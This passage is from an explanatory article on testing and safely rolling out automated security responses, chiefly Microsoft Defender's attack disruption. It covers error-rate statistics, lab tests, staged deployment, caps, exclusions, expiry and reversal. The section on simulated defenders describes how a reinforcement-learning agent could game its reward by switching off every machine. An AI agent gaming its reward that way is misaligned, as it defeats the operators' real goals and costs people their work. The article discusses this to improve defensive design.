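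Precision also leaves out attacks that the software did not act on. Software that takes 99 correct actions and one mistaken one has a precision of 99%, whether it missed one attack or 1,000. Microsoft's own figures suggest that such misses can be common. In *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity*, Dor Fenigshtein (2025) reports that Microsoft began to take weak signals on critical servers more seriously, and that 40% of the resulting incidents were of a kind it had previously missed. Before that change, the detectors could have been 99% precise and still have missed every incident of that kind.

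How many attacks the software misses also depends on which products the customer has bought. Microsoft says customers without its product for online applications won't get detections that need signals from that product.

### Outside tests and reported misfires

In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) attacked a lab of eight machines 20 times while Defender XDR protected it. Both work for Horizon3.ai, which sells the automated attack tool they used. They meant to test agents that adjust Defender's settings, but Defender's own automatic actions kept changing the results.

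On 18 May, before any agent had changed a setting, automatic containment blocked the attack tool 111 times. Two days later, in the same lab with the same settings, it blocked the tool 991 times. Alerts left over from earlier attacks may have contributed to the increase by raising a machine's risk score and making Defender act more readily. After Prinos and Brush began clearing these alerts between experiments, the counts before any agent changed a setting were 2 and 71. But new kinds of block also appeared during those days, so Microsoft may have changed something as well. A customer who ran only one test could have got any of these four results.

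Defender applied nearly all its containment to the account from which the attack tool started. The tool also used administrator accounts and several others, but Defender contained none of them.

A second lab test had almost the opposite result. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper for the SANS Institute, examined whether an attacker could make automatic defences lock out an organisation's own staff. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Enriquez simulated an intruder's activity across a network with 18 accounts. Defender disabled all 18, including the domain administrator's, and nobody could get into the directory.

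Each of those 18 actions could count as correct, since the accounts appeared to be under an intruder's control. The software might therefore have had 100% precision while shutting down the whole organisation. A lab with 18 accounts is a poor model of a company with 5,000, where an attacker would probably need some control over many accounts before the software could do the same there. The result still strengthens the earlier case for limiting the total number of actions.

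Enriquez also describes a real incident from spring 2025. An employee typed a password into a phishing site, and within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't know Defender had done this, so they thought an intruder was spreading and called in the security leadership. Defender's response was reasonable, but a clear message to the analysts would have prevented most of the trouble. Defender labels such incidents "Attack Disruption", but the label only helps people who know what it means.

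Microsoft told CSO Online that it had no comment on the paper. It advises customers to leave attack disruption on and to exclude particular users or devices where necessary.

MITRE, which publishes the ATT&CK catalogue, also runs public evaluations of commercial products. Prinos and Brush point out that the results omit the settings that vendors changed to improve their scores, so a customer using different settings may not get the same protection.

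### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose software makes n independent decisions and a careful review finds no errors. If its true error rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

An automated system that makes 300 decisions without an error could still have a true error rate of about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 decisions without an error. If the system makes even a few errors, considerably more decisions are needed to show the same limits.

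| Errors found | Decisions needed to show a rate below 1% | Decisions needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

Few customers could check Microsoft's 99% figure this way. A company that isolates two laptops a month makes only 24 isolation decisions a year. Even if all 24 were right, the true error rate could still be as high as 12%. The company would need more than 12 years to reach 300 decisions.

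It can learn something more useful much sooner by counting wrong isolations per month instead of per action. If the software would have isolated no healthy laptops in 30 days, the true average is probably no more than three a month, and the help desk in the earlier example could release 44. One such month is therefore decent evidence that the mistakes would be manageable, even though it barely helps distinguish 99% precision from 80%.

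All these calculations assume that errors are independent, but often they aren't. ITPro's *Microsoft Defender drops "downpour" of false ransomware alerts on customers* describes how one code error led Defender to report ransomware at many customers, often because of ordinary Office files, so thousands of those alerts count as one mistake. Likewise, the 991 blocks in Prinos and Brush's lab include repeats of the same decision, because Defender blocks a contained account again each time it tries to connect.

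Survey statisticians have a rough correction for correlated errors. If decisions come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between errors within a group, then n decisions count as about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, 3,000 alerts, with 30 from each of 100 detection rules and a correlation of 0.5, count as only about 194 independent decisions. A test with no errors would therefore show an error rate below about 1.5%, not the 0.1% it would show if all 3,000 decisions were independent.

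### Finding the attacks that software closed

By the same arithmetic, as noted earlier, if a random sample of 300 closed alerts contains no attacks, there could still be up to about 100 missed attacks a day among 10,000 closed alerts. A more realistic number might be five, and a sample of 300 would then have only a 14% chance of including any of them.

Reviewers can do better by checking more of the alerts where a missed attack is more likely or would do more harm. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 alerts involve administrators, servers or missing data, and those 500 include four of the five missed attacks. If reviewers check 200 of the 500 and 100 of the other 9,500, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one missed attack for the same amount of work.

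To estimate the total number of attacks from such a sample, the team has to weight the results, counting each attack found in the first group as 2.5 attacks and each one found in the second as 95. Even if all 100 alerts sampled from the larger group are clean, up to 3% of that group, or about 280 alerts, could still be attacks. An attacker who learns which alerts get extra checks can target only ordinary laptops, which is a reason to keep sampling alerts from those laptops at random.

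Planting attacks lets the team estimate the software's miss rate, because the team knows how many attacks there were. If the software manages to contain all 30 planted attacks, its miss rate on similar attacks is probably below 10%. Thirty copies of one attack would be much weaker evidence than 30 varied ones, and the result doesn't cover techniques the testers didn't think of. Planted attacks also can't show how often the software acts against healthy machines, so the team has to test it on ordinary work too.

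Testers need their own record of each attack. Defender reports blocks by some rules at most once an hour per process, so its logs can understate what it stopped. The attack tool's records showed 15 cases in which something had prevented an attack from running, but Prinos and Brush found no matching block in Defender's data for two of them. The logs can also overstate the number of attacks. One rule against password theft produced 55 events during the tests, but ordinary Windows processes set off most of them.

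### Defenders trained in simulated networks

Simulation seems to offer a way around small samples, because software can practise against millions of attacks. The CAGE challenges are public competitions in which researchers train agents to defend a simulated network. They mostly use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from a numerical reward.

In *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023) reviewed this work for research centres at Georgetown University and the UK's Alan Turing Institute, and found no such system in operational use. The attackers in the CAGE challenges followed simple scripts, and one agent had a separate neural network for each of the two attackers it might face. Agents struggled when the attackers changed tactics or the simulated network changed slightly. The designers had fixed the number of inputs and possible actions before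 training, so it was unclear how to add a computer to an agent's network.

The reward can also be wrong. An agent rewarded only for keeping malware off every machine could succeed by switching them all off. A better simulator wouldn't correct that, since the agent would be doing what the reward encouraged. The designers would also have to penalise lost work in the reward.

Lohn and colleagues recommended more varied test environments, partly to reduce the overconfidence that comes from training an agent to pass a particular test. They also wanted operators to be able to redirect or stop an agent and review its decisions afterwards. CSET's *Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense* called the barriers surmountable.

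Prinos and Brush's 2026 experiment shows that it can be hard to measure an automated agent's contribution when other security software is also acting. A more detailed simulated network would not necessarily remove this difficulty, which applies to agents built on reinforcement learning as well as the language-model agents they tested. The designer of a simulator knows what each defensive action does, but in their lab the agents switched on blocking rules in Defender, which was also making its own decisions. The agents' rules accounted for only 1.8% of the recorded blocks with one model and 0.7% with the other. On those figures, crediting the agents with every block would have overstated their contribution at least fiftyfold, although the true shares were probably somewhat higher because Defender reported hourly.

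Good simulated results are therefore a reason to start testing on real systems, and a poor reason to skip any of the stages below.

### From replay to unattended use

Suppose a company with 2,000 laptops wants software to isolate compromised ones. It could introduce the software in the following stages, much as vendors release updates. The numbers are examples, and each organisation should set its own from the cost rule and its help desk's capacity.

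| Stage | Begin when | Move on when | Stop or go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past incidents | Logs are complete and the team knows which incidents were real | The software catches most known attacks sooner than staff did, with fewer than 20 wrong isolations a month | It needed information that wasn't available at the time |
| Audit mode | Replay has succeeded and all important log sources are working | 30 days pass, including a month-end, with no more than five wrong decisions | One cause would have isolated more than ten healthy laptops |
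| Action on 50 low-value laptops | Staff have practised releasing a laptop | 60 days pass, the software contains at least 28 of 30 planted attacks, and staff reverse every mistake within an hour | Staff can't release a laptop, or the software acts outside the group |
| Wider use, one department at a time | The cap, the protected list and night cover are in place | Each department has a month without serious disruption | Five of the last 20 isolations were wrong, or the software misses a planted attack that it used to catch |

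In a replay, the team has to hide everything that arrived after the moment of decision, such as the analyst's notes or a malware report from the following day. It should also use incidents that nobody used to tune the software, though there may be too few of these for a reliable test. The Illinois centre knew of 11 successful attacks in four years, and software that caught all 11 could still miss about one in four future attacks. A replay also can't show how an attacker would respond. The recorded intruder carries on as before, whereas the ransomware attackers in Microsoft's 2023 case switched accounts.

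In audit mode, the software processes live data but doesn't carry out its responses. Analysts should judge each case before they see what the software would have done. According to Prinos and Brush, Microsoft recommends running Defender's blocking rules in audit mode for 30 days so that customers can find legitimate programs that need an exception. Thirty days will include a month-end but may miss the annual accounts or a major software upgrade, so the team should also replay data from those periods.

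Microsoft validates new detectors for attack disruption in audit mode, then releases them gradually. A customer can do something similar by opting out, because alerts continue without the automatic actions, according to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*. But Microsoft warns that opting out greatly increases risk, and a month is a long time to go without automatic containment. A company that already uses the feature may do better to leave it on and review every action.

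The first live stage tests things that audit mode can't, such as whether isolation works on a home network and whether the employee knows whom to call. IT staff's laptops are convenient to test, but they run unusual tools and may produce more mistakes than an accountant's would, so the group should include some volunteers from other departments. Fifty laptops will probably see no real attack in two months, so testers have to plant attacks to learn how the system handles them.

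If results worsen, the software should return to audit mode rather than be switched off, so that the team keeps collecting evidence. The threshold for this has to allow for chance. If the team accepts one wrong isolation in ten, software with that error rate would get five or more wrong out of 20 only about 4% of the time. With a threshold of five and one check a month, the team would return good software to audit mode about once every two years, which is tolerable if it stays there only a few weeks.

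An attacker could try to provoke this withdrawal by causing wrong isolations. The team should therefore find out why the mistakes happened before treating the software as faulty, and have extra analysts on duty while automatic action is off. The team should also return an affected action to an earlier stage after introducing a new model or detection rule, or losing an important log source, even if no mistakes have appeared.

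### Capping the number of actions

A cap limits how many actions the software can take in a given period, for example five laptops an hour and ten a day. In Enriquez's lab, a cap of three an hour would have left 15 of the 18 accounts working for the first hour, long enough for someone to notice.

A cap on automatic isolations also limits the defence. If ransomware reaches 50 laptops in an hour, a cap of five leaves 45 connected. An attacker can exploit this by provoking five isolations with harmless but suspicious activity, then starting the real attack on a sixth machine.

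The system should therefore phone someone who can raise the cap within minutes when it is reached. The team can also reserve part of the cap for the strongest evidence, such as files being encrypted, so that weak alerts can't use all of it. Separate caps for each department stop one faulty rule from disconnecting the whole payroll team, though a company-wide cap is still necessary.

Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* advises customers to contain no more than 100 devices at a time, because containing more could slow down other computers. A customer still needs its own cap based on how much disruption it can bear.

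### Protecting critical systems

Attack disruption lets customers exclude accounts, groups of devices and internet addresses from automatic action. Microsoft recommends against exclusions because they weaken protection against serious attacks. Trend Micro, another security vendor, recommends excluding critical devices from certain actions because a response could interrupt important services.

The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to, because Microsoft blocks only certain kinds of traffic, in certain directions, on directory servers and some other critical servers. It reserves automatic full isolation for ordinary workstations. A customer whose software can block only some of a server's traffic needs fewer exclusions than one whose software can only disconnect the server or do nothing.

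An attacker who discovers which accounts or machines are excluded from automatic responses will try to work from one of them, so ordinary staff shouldn't be able to read the list of exclusions. Like a list of addresses that software may never block, it also needs prompt human review of alerts about its entries and a review date for each entry.

Barring the software from ever disabling an emergency administrator account is usually worth the risk. Without this exclusion, a mistake like the one in Enriquez's lab could lock out everyone able to reverse it. Nobody should use the account for daily work, so any login can raise an urgent alert.

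Exclusions can also have wider effects than staff expect. Excluding a group of devices from attack disruption also affects automated investigation on them. *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (trackr.live, 2026) quotes Microsoft's documentation as saying that exceptions written for manual isolation also apply to automatic isolation. An exception that let an analyst keep a backup program running could later leave an attacker with a connection.

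### Letting actions expire

Automatic expiry limits the harm from a mistake that nobody notices. Attack disruption releases a contained account within five days. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that automatic device isolation also ends after a set period, and that staff can end it sooner. Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* describes a playbook that lets customers adjust the time limit for isolation without approval.

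An attacker can wait for an automatic action to expire. If software isolates an infected laptop for 12 hours at six on a Friday evening and nobody looks at it, the malware is back on the network on Saturday morning. The software should warn staff well before an action expires. If the evidence is strong and nobody has investigated, it should extend the action and phone the manager on call, but it should do this only once, because unlimited extensions would defeat the purpose of an expiry time. The time limit should also suit the action. An hour may be long enough to block a shared internet address, while an ordinary laptop can usually stay isolated until the next working day.

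### Testing the way back

Staff can release devices and accounts from Defender's incident page, but Microsoft warns them to finish the investigation first because an early release could let the attacker resume. The same page can show which actions are still in force, which the team needs to know after a large mistake. The general history lists only what the software did in the past.

Releasing an isolated device may be slow or fail. Microsoft says that devices behind some web proxies may not recover from isolation, and that laptops that send all their traffic through a company VPN lose contact with Defender's service once isolated. It offers a script that forces a release, but only for certain versions of Windows. Each script works on one device and expires after three days. Isolating a server also cuts off any virtual machines it hosts.

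Containment is harder to reverse when it affects many accounts. Prinos and Brush found that they couldn't release contained accounts with a program and had to do it by hand in Microsoft's portal. At one minute each, 200 accounts would take more than three hours. Only a Global Administrator, one of the most powerful roles in a Microsoft system, can release them, so a company needs someone with that role on call at night.

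Making a response easy to reverse also helps attackers. An attacker who controls an administrator's account can restore other disabled accounts, and one who sounds convincing on the phone can persuade the help desk to do it. For important accounts, a second person should confirm the restoration after calling the owner on a known number. Ordinary software can also undo a response by accident. Microsoft gives the example of a program that regularly checks that all current employees have working accounts, and re-enables an account that attack disruption has just disabled.

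The team should rehearse awkward cases, such as a laptop on a hotel network at the weekend, and time each one from the first phone call until the user can work again. The measured time can then replace the guess in the cost rule.
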